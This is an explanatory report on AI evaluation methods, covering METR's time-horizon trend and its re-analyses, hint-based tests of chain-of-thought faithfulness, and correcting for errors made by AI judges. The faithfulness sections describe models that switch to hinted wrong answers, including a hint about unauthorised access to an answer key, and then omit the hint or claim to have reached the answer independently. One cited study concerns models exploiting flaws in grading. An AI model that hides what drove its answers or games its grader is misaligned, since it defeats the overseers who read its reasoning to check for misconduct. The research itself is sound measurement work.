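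The borrowed figures help explain why the long-term trend hardly moved. From GPT-4 (0314) to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times under version 1.0 and 6.5 times under version 1.1, because the starting figure fell and the final one rose. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, only the final figure changed, which adds 0.15 of a doubling over nearly seven years. The line through the combined figures also fits slightly less well than the original did. METR never tested the earliest models on the new tasks, so the nearly unchanged slope is weak evidence that those tasks would have given the same long-term trend.

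The new post-2023 doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, so it is a reasonable check only when the two versions use separate sets. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, 155 came from the old one, though METR had updated some of them. When two estimates share most of their data, chance should move them up or down together, so even a modest gap between them can be meaningful.

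If the two estimates were independent, a rough calculation from their published intervals would put the gap at about 1.4 standard errors, below the threshold of 1.96. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would be 2.0 standard errors, just above it. METR did not publish the correlation, but one could estimate it by resampling the task families and calculating both doubling times from each sample.

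METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that version 1.1 therefore estimates a slightly different quantity. It considers the new suite better and labels it as current, but keeps the version 1.0 results on the same page. Anyone who cites a doubling time should give both the version and the starting year, because the starting year changes the figure more than the version does.

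### The regularisation mistake

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its results without rerunning any models. The mistake was in the program that fitted the curves. It penalised large values of *β* (regularisation), which made every curve slightly shallower than the data implied.

A shallower curve raises the estimated 50% horizon of a strong model, because most tasks in the suite are shorter than that horizon. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, and the suite has few longer ones. The fitted curve reaches 50% at 5.7 hours with a *β* of 0.8, and at 7.2 hours with a *β* of 0.7. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so a shallower curve lowers the estimate.

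The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The mistake had therefore exaggerated both the latest horizons and their growth. The January doubling times predate the correction. The effect on the trend was probably small, since a 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling and the post-2023 trend covers more than six doublings.

METR disclosed the change in one line of the update log on its web page, writing only that a regularisation mistake had "affected our measurements". Readers could not tell which models' horizons had changed, in which direction or by how much. Barry (2026), in a research note for METR, later gave the formulas, an explanation and a comparison of the old and corrected horizons for every model.

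Barry also tested other choices in the analysis and found that many lower the latest horizons further. The standard curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, so a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. When Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

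| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but down 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Treating no task as longer than eight hours | Down 10–15% |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Down about 30%, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is plausible |

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell so much without the public tasks because a few of them, in machine-learning research, had a large influence on it. On one, its success rate was 100%, compared with 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are probably genuine.

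The correction for task lengths addresses a bias caused by errors in the recorded times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that METR overestimated, since an overestimate moves a task up the ranking. This inflates the horizons of models that can solve them.

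Under most of these alternatives, the horizons stay within METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Barry considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

### Outside re-analyses

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models in October. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate this relationship from the data. In their fuller statistical model, each AI has an ability and each task has a hidden difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes humans, its task family and a remainder specific to that task.

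The time humans took to complete a task predicted its difficulty well overall, but hardly at all for tasks that took between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. They compared their methods with a version of METR's curve that uses the same *β* for every model, which Barry had found to predict better than the standard one. Their methods scored better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

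Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis does not challenge the exponential growth. Their estimates of each AI's ability, rescaled to fit METR's chart, were almost identical to METR's horizons. The chart therefore seems to track ability well even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

They also found that METR's repeated attempts carry less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If every attempt were independent, the comparison method would predict that about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI at one task would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. More attempts at the same tasks would therefore add little information, and METR needs more tasks to narrow its intervals.

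*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, examined the human times instead. METR's fit treats each time as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts. Including the uncertainty in the times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that people often fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

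The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor. The line on a logarithmic chart then moves up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler identifies one such error but could not test for it. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If the recorded times are right for the short tasks but typical professionals would need twice as long for the long ones, the latest horizons would double while GPT-4's stayed the same. There would then be 7.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be about 13% shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

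Barry's correction for errors in task lengths lowers the latest horizons, while ErnestScribbler's treatment of failed attempts raises them. Both objections are reasonable, so an estimate such as "this model has a 12-hour horizon" could be too high or too low by more than the error from the regularisation mistake. The evidence that horizons are growing rapidly is stronger. But none of these re-analyses is a replication, because they all used METR's tasks and runs and so would share any bias in the choice of tasks.

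Agreement about past growth also doesn't settle how it will continue. An earlier re-analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted four statistical models to the version 1.1 data. The models described past growth about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, the version 1.1 suite had too few difficult tasks for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of that interval was an extrapolation. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

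On 20 November, METR published a new version, TH2, with the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

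That doubling time is about 110 days, or 3.6 months. Whether it looks fast depends on the period used for comparison, since version 1.1 gives 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, which is close to version 1.1's post-2023 figure. The original paper's figure was seven months. Comparing 3.6 months with seven would combine the effect of changing the period with any real acceleration.

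In October, Nguyen and Fithian had pointed out another problem with extending a trend with longer tasks. Human time predicts difficulty differently between 2 and 30 minutes, and it may do so again above 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly with length above 30 hours, a small improvement in a model could add days to its horizon. Running the same models on both suites, as METR did with o3, shows whether the suites agree where they overlap, but not how human time relates to difficulty for tasks longer than any in the old suite.

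Human times are also harder to obtain for such long tasks. If expert estimates for them are as noisy as Barry found for the earlier suite, a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take from 10 to 160 hours. Kinniment and colleagues include a section of robustness checks, and appendices on estimating difficulty and diagnostics for the horizons.

The report also covers work that is hard to grade automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer time horizon on tasks that a program can easily grade therefore doesn't imply the same progress in the judgement that research requires.

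*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader version of this objection. It compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply company figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

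The comparison uses figures produced in very different ways. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons instead of using METR runs of those models. The companies' figures also come from different tasks with different standards of success. The gap is therefore poor evidence that METR's measurements are wrong, but it is a good reason not to read them as the length of job that a company can hand over to an AI.

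METR similarly warns that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that the people it times are new to the work, so they are slower than employees who know the project. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when someone assesses their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

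## Chain-of-thought faithfulness labelled by three classifiers

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it gives the real reasons for the model's answer. Deciding whether it does takes interpretation, whereas a program can mark a software task as passed or failed. Faithfulness matters for safety because people often read chains of thought to check models for misconduct, and they learn less if the reasoning omits what drove the answer.

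### The hint test

Nobody can observe a model's real reasons directly, so the hint test supplies one. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint toward a different answer, often a wrong one. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a judge checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is

rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

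Answers that did not switch are left out, because nothing suggests that the hint affected them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six types of hint. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, one type was an answer suggested by the user, and another was a symbol marking the desired answers in a set of examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged that the reasoning referred to the hint for 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's switched answers and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's.

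Sources disagree about what the 39% covers. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) describes it as the rate for sycophantic hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. Young's companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), describes it as the rate across all six hint types. VentureBeat also reports it as an overall figure, and gives a separate rate of 41% for Claude when the hint claimed unauthorised access to the answer. The 39% is therefore an average over different hints, and the model may have acknowledged some much more often than others.

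### Three labels for each switched answer

In March 2026, Young tested how much such a rate depends on the classifier that labels the reasoning. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 questions: all 198 from GPQA-Diamond and 300 from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of five written hints, all naming the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 of the 29,880 hinted attempts, or 34%.

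Three classifiers labelled the reasoning behind each switch:

- A word-pattern search looked for phrases such as "professor suggests" or "answer key database".
- A combined classifier accepted everything that matched a pattern and sent the rest to a panel of three language models (GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash), which decided by majority vote.
- Claude Sonnet 4 labelled every case by itself.

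They rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the cases as faithful.

Weighted by number of cases, Young's rates for the word-pattern classifier average 74.5% across the 12 models but 81.9% across the five hint types, a difference of more than 700 cases. Both sets of rates should describe the same labels, so at least one set is wrong. The other two classifiers have no such discrepancy, so the comparison below uses those two.

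| Hint | What the model is told about the wrong answer | Switched answers | Combined classifier | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 97% | 54% |
| Consistency | The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 69% | 36% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list it as the answer key | 1,531 | 60% | 70% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 81% | 78% |
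| Unethical | It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 88% | 79% |

### Measuring agreement on the sycophancy hints

The classifiers differed most on the sycophancy hints:

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Combined: faithful** | 1,095 | 883 |
| **Combined: unfaithful** | 2 | 54 |

They agreed on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 of the 2,034 cases, or 56.5%. Two classifiers that assigned labels at random would also agree on some cases, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

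κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two classifiers assigned labels independently, each at its own rate of "faithful" labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The combined classifier labelled 97.2% of these cases faithful and Sonnet 53.9%. By chance, both labels would be "faithful" in 0.972 × 0.539 = 52.4% of cases and "unfaithful" in 0.028 × 0.461 = 1.3%, so *p*ₑ is 53.7%. Kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

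Kappa is this low because the two classifiers labelled cases unfaithful at very different rates, so it could not have exceeded 0.064. The classifiers agreed almost as much as those rates allowed. Of the 56 cases that the combined classifier labelled unfaithful, Sonnet labelled 54 unfaithful too.

McNemar's test checks whether two classifiers label different shares of the same cases as faithful. It uses only the cases on which they disagree. If both were equally generous, these should split about evenly between the two directions. With *b* cases in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

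χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (883 − 2)² / 885 = 877

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes that the cases are independent, but the same question can appear up to 12 times, once for each model. The test therefore understates the uncertainty, though this could hardly explain a split of 883 to 2. The result shows that the combined classifier labels more cases as faithful, but it doesn't show which classifier is right.

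### Mention and dependence

The split is lopsided because the two classifiers apply different criteria. Young gives the example of a model that notes the professor's suggestion of B, analyses the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The combined classifier labels this reasoning faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet labels it unfaithful because it was instructed to accept only reasoning that depends on the hint, and to reject reasoning that mentions the hint and then checks the answer independently.

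Mention is the better standard for checking whether a reader of the reasoning would learn about the hint, while dependence is better for checking whether the reasoning discloses why the model switched answers. In Young's example, the model switched to B, a wrong answer, after seeing the hint, so the statement in its reasoning that it reached B independently is probably false, and a test for mention alone would miss this.

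The panel of language models contributed little to the disagreement. It received the same instructions as Sonnet but classified only cases that matched no word pattern. If the word-pattern rates by hint type are correct, nearly all of the 883 disputed cases matched a pattern and so never reached the panel. The combined classifier therefore applied a different standard to pattern matches than to other cases.

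The judges were also given different amounts of text. The panel received the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, while Sonnet received up to 8,000, taken from the beginning and the end. Models' median reasoning length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, or very roughly 3,300 to 15,000 characters, so neither judge received the full reasoning of the wordier models.

Results can depend even more on which part of the output a classifier reads. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they know. However, the system message asked for the final answer as a single letter, so the models had little reason to explain themselves there.

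### Definitions and labelling errors

Different definitions don't explain all the disagreement. If one classifier only applied a stricter standard, the other would be the one labelling nearly all the disputed cases faithful, as happens for sycophancy. On grader hints, the two faithfulness rates are only 3 percentage points apart, yet the classifiers disagreed on 543 of 2,829 cases (19%). Only the combined classifier labelled 313 of these faithful, and only Sonnet labelled the other 230 faithful, so most of the disagreement cancels out in the overall rates.

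For metadata hints, by contrast, Sonnet alone labelled 297 cases faithful, while the combined classifier alone labelled 151 faithful. In one example, the reasoning referred to the "expected format" without naming the metadata. The reasoning matched none of the patterns, but Sonnet classified the phrase as an indirect reference to the hint. A human reader might agree with either classifier. Across all five hint types, the classifiers disagreed on 27% of cases, about twice the 13-point difference between their overall rates.

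Researchers can measure the effect of a definition by keeping the judge and the outputs fixed and changing only the judge's instructions. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) does this with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. The strict definition required the reasoning to acknowledge using the clue (METR's word for a hint). The relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step of working out the answer from the clue. Under the strict definition, o3 found models unreliable even on complicated clues, but under the relaxed one it rated over 97% of outputs faithful once the clues were hard enough that models could not confidently solve them without written reasoning.

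For these harder clues, METR staff then read every output that the relaxed judge had labelled unfaithful and found that some were faithful. This review could not catch unfaithful reasoning that the judge had labelled faithful.

### Ranking the models

The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the combined classifier (98.9%) but seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 changed order. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* nevertheless describes the relative rankings as stable across the same two classifiers.

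Part of Qwen's fall comes from how the cases were averaged. Sonnet labelled 24% of Qwen's switched answers faithful on sycophancy hints but 96% on grader hints, so Qwen's overall rate depends heavily on how often each hint type made it switch. If each hint type counts equally, Qwen's rate under Sonnet is 69.5%, which puts it third instead of seventh. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale stays first, but its rate drops from 89.9% to 74.6%. A ranking of models by faithfulness therefore needs a stated rule for weighting hint types as well as a stated definition of faithfulness.

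### Checks against human labels

Young had no human labels against which to check either the 82.6% or the 69.7%. Even if the classifiers had agreed, they could have made the same mistake. But the labels for each case are public, so people could read a sample of the 883 disputed cases and judge mention and dependence separately.

An earlier study had such a check, and its main judge did poorly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, labelled 100 switched answers by hand and compared the labels with those of two LLM judges. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report. The human annotators found an acknowledgement in 16 of the 100 cases.

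| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that matched the human label | 80 | 87 |
| Real acknowledgements found, of 16 | 5 | 4 |
| False acknowledgements | 9 | 1 |
| Acknowledgement rate according to the judge | 14% | 5% |

An accuracy of 80% is lower than the 84% a judge would have scored by always answering "not acknowledged". GPT-4o was the more accurate judge but gave the worse estimate of the overall rate, at 5% compared with 16% from the human labels. The estimate from gpt-oss-20b was close to the human figure because its false positives nearly offset the acknowledgements it missed. With enough human labels, researchers can correct a measured rate for such errors.

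LLM judges can do better on other tasks. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studies models that raise their score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Its judges decided whether a text openly described the exploit and whether a response used it. Two people independently labelled 120 of the same items. The judges matched the human labels in 88% of comparisons (kappa 0.76), and the two people matched each other in 93% (kappa 0.85). Agreement between people is a realistic standard for a judge, because a judge is unlikely to agree with people much more than they agree with one another.

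In one group of 15 prompts, both people found 11 that described the exploit, but the judge found only 8. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so the 0.76 can't be compared directly with the 0.06 for Young's sycophancy cases.

### From 39% to 75%

For DeepSeek-R1, Young's combined classifier gave a faithfulness rate of 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8%. Both labelled the same 1,193 switched answers, so the 20-point difference comes entirely from the labelling. Chen and colleagues reported 39%, another 36 points lower, but for a different set of outputs. Young did not run either classifier on those outputs, so we cannot tell how much of the 36-point gap comes from the choice of classifier.

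The averages are not equivalent either. Young's 74.8% gives more weight to hints that caused more switches. If the five types count equally, Sonnet's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 66.6%. Chen and colleagues also included a sixth type, the visual marker. Young left out the corresponding test, which reordered the answer options, because it added no text for the reasoning to acknowledge. Adding a sixth type that the model never acknowledged would lower the equal-weight average to 55.5%. These differences could therefore explain up to 19 of the 36 points, but only if Chen and colleagues weighted the types equally and DeepSeek-R1 almost never acknowledged the visual marker.

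Young's hints were more explicit than the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues had a user suggest an answer and ask what the model thought, whereas Young's hint cited a Stanford professor and called the answer well established. In the hint about unauthorised access, Chen and colleagues let the model decide whether to use the information, while Young told the model to use it. Young concedes that such wording may make models more likely both to switch answers and to acknowledge the hint.

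The two studies also used different versions of DeepSeek-R1. Young lists the model as DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released in late May 2025, after Chen and colleagues had published. The update may have changed how the model refers to hints, but separating this from the effect of the wording would require running both versions on the same prompts.

It is unclear which judge's standard was looser. *Lie to Me* describes Sonnet's definition of acknowledgement as broader than the one Chen and colleagues used. But *Reasoning for No Reason* describes the earlier judge as looking for a reference to the hint, which would be a looser standard than dependence on it. If that description is complete, the difference in definitions would have raised the earlier rate, so it could not explain why that rate was lower.

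The choice of cases may also affect the measured rate. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Cornish and Rogers, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases, but helpful hints in less than 2%, so a test that mixes the two kinds could produce almost any rate in between. Under another protocol, in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged one misleading cue 59% of the time.

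Models also sometimes switch to the hinted answer by chance. METR raises this objection to Anthropic's earlier hint tests, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question or solve it on a second attempt. METR instead used questions with whole-number answers and kept only those the model had failed in all ten attempts.

Young compared one answer without a hint to one answer with it, and did not measure how often models would have switched anyway. The reordering test gives a rough estimate, since it led models to the target answer in 186 of 5,976 attempts (3%). If chance switches were that common throughout, they would make up about 9% of Young's cases overall but 28% of the consistency cases, where switches were rarer. Some of the reasoning that Sonnet called unfaithful on consistency hints may therefore have been an honest account of an answer that the hint did not influence.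 Chance switches would tend to lower the measured faithfulness rate, so they do not help explain why Young's rate is higher than Chen and colleagues'.

### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava question the hint test itself. They argue that a short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested five models, mostly small, on questions that take several steps of reasoning.

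Zaman and Srivastava base one of their arguments on sampling many answers to the same question. When a professor had suggested the answer, the chance that at least one sample from a small Gemma model acknowledged the hint rose steadily with the number of samples, to close to 90% with 16. For hints hidden in metadata, more samples made little difference. They argue that the steady rise and the contrast between hint types are hard to explain if acknowledgement occurs at random.

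But a fixed chance of acknowledging the hint in each answer would produce much the same pattern. On one question set, the Gemma model acknowledged the professor hint in 17% of single answers. If each of 16 samples had an independent 17% chance, at least one would acknowledge the hint 95% of the time. For the metadata hint, the single-answer rate was 0.4%, which gives only 7% after 16 samples. The experiment therefore can't distinguish incomplete reasoning from reasoning that is only occasionally faithful.

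Zaman and Srivastava's causal experiment is stronger evidence. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor's hint, but that never mentioned it, and placed this reasoning after the original question, without the hint. In all three small models and on all three question sets, this made the hinted answer more probable than the model's original reasoning did. The written reasoning therefore carried some of the hint's influence and was not just a justification added afterwards. It could still be misleading, since a persuasive argument for the wrong answer can change a model's answer without any mention of the hint it came from.

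Someone monitoring a model may care more about whether its reasoning reveals that it used a clue than about whether it admits doing so. METR tested this by having o3 read a model's reasoning without seeing the prompt and judge whether the model had used a clue. o3 recognised 99.3% of the outputs that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. It detected the use of simple clues about as often, even though the models often did not acknowledge using them. The models usually ignored clues under ordinary prompts, so METR wrote a prompt to make them use the clues reliably. METR warns that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

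## Comparing two conditions when the AI judge makes mistakes

An AI judge that makes mistakes can still be used to compare two prompts or two models fairly if its error rates are the same for both. The measured difference will usually be too small, but it will point in the right direction. If the judge wrongly flags more answers in one condition than in the other, it can exaggerate a difference, hide it or create one that does not exist. The judge's overall accuracy does not show whether its error rates differ between the two conditions.

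### Pressure to describe things that do not exist

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied this problem in an experiment on how models respond to pressure. Six models answered 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists. A follow-up message then continued the conversation, and the outcome was the share of replies that made an unsupported claim about the invented thing. The main check used four follow-up messages (the arms of the experiment):

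- Neutral asked the model to reconsider.
- Certainty expressed confidence in the model's knowledge.
- Confidence also stated that the thing existed and requested an answer without hedging.
- Existence told the model to assume that the thing existed and answer directly.

An automatic scorer labelled the replies with fixed rules and sent unclear cases to DeepSeek V4 Pro. To check the scorer, Crayton had Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3 relabel 1,200 replies, covering all four follow-ups for 300 combinations of model and question. Neither model came from a family that the study had tested or used for scoring, and neither was given the scorer's labels or the hypotheses. The differences below are in percentage points.

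| Comparison | Automatic scorer | Mistral (95% interval) | MiniMax | Mistral labels to change to erase the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty − neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) | +2.3 | 7 of 600 |
| Confidence − neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | +10.7 | 21 of 600 |
| Confidence − existence | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 | 50 of 600 |

The automatic scorer overstated the effect of the certainty message by 7.0 points compared with Mistral (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Under Mistral's labels, the remaining effect could easily be zero.

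The last column gives a worst case. Mistral and MiniMax disagreed on 57 of the 1,200 replies (4.75%), or about 29 in every 600. If that many labels were wrong and all the errors favoured the same arm, correcting them would erase the first two differences but not the third. In practice, the disagreements partly cancelled, and the two models' estimates differed by at most 3.7 points.

A conventional accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. On a separate, balanced sample of 288 replies from six arms, the scorer matched Mistral's label 92.4% of the time. But among the replies that Mistral labeled free of unsupported claims, the scorer wrongly flagged anywhere from 1 of 38 in one arm to 7 of 21 in another. These samples are too small to establish that the error rates differ (p = 0.105), so the comparison on identical replies is better evidence.

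Claude Sonnet 5 also labelled the 288 replies and agreed with Mistral on 94.8% of them. Crayton calls this corroboration, not independent validation. Claude judged the same replies under the same framing, was scored against the same Mistral labels, and was one of the six models under test. An unclear instruction or a misleading reply can lead every judge to the same mistake. Mistral and MiniMax also shared replies and a rubric, so the same concern applies to their agreement, though to a lesser degree. Crayton acknowledges that their agreement does not show that either is right, and the study has no human labels.

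Better labels also do not fix a comparison between prompts that ask for different things. A model told to assume that a film exists may describe it hypothetically because the prompt allows this. So although the 16.7-point difference in the last row is stable under re-labelling, it does not measure the effect of pressure alone.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

Two rates describe the errors of a judge that marks answers right or wrong. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of truly right answers that it marks right. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks wrong. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge will mark a share *p* of its answers right, made up of right answers it recognises and wrong answers it lets through:

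*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives *p* = θ(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) + (1 − *q*₀), so

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. The correction requires a judge that does better than chance, meaning that *q*₀ + *q*₁ is greater than 1.

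Suppose models A and B are both right 60% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for A and only 0.6 for B, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more convincing.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Share the judge marks right | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 71% | 11 points |
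| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on model A divides the gap by 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. This would be right if the judge made the same errors on both models, because it would have shrunk a true gap of 10 points to 7. Here the judge's errors produce the whole gap, and the correction enlarges it.

A medical study shows that error rates can differ this much between real models. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt reduced the rate of unsafe, overconfident answers by 24.7 points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge, but by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 1,200 pairs. GPT-5.4-nano labelled far more answers unsafe overall. The share of answers labelled unsafe differed between the judges by 54 points for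 Gemini 3.5 Flash and by only 5 points for Grok 4.3, so a comparison of those two models would depend largely on the choice of judge.

### Calibration sets

Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Its size affects the uncertainty of the corrected score. With *n* judged answers, and a calibration set of *m*₁ right and *m*₀ wrong ones, the variance is approximately

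[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

The first term comes from the judged answers and the other two from the calibration set. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 of model A's answers, and the calibration set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The 95% interval for A's corrected accuracy is about ±8 points, compared with ±3 if the calculation ignores the judge's errors. With unlimited judged answers, the corrected interval would still be ±7. With a calibration set of the same size for B, the interval for the difference between the two models' accuracies is about ±14 points.

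Measuring A's accuracy directly with those 200 labels also gives about ±7 points, so this judge saves no labelling. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both are at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the model being judged is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

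The share of right answers in the calibration set can differ from the share in the test, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both. Crayton applied the correction to the difference between the confidence and neutral messages, using separate error rates for each arm. The correction reduced the difference from the automatic scorer's 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The estimate moved in the right direction, but 48 calibration replies per arm were too few for the result to be useful.

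The correction also becomes unstable when *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, known as Youden's *J*, is close to zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an extreme case. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, whose correct answers are known. Based on those correct answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

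| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting the judge's marks with the same error rates for both models made a wrong estimate much worse, and the resulting interval did not reveal the problem. PPI++ starts with an estimate from each model's human labels and adjusts it using the judge's marks on the remaining answers, giving those marks less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

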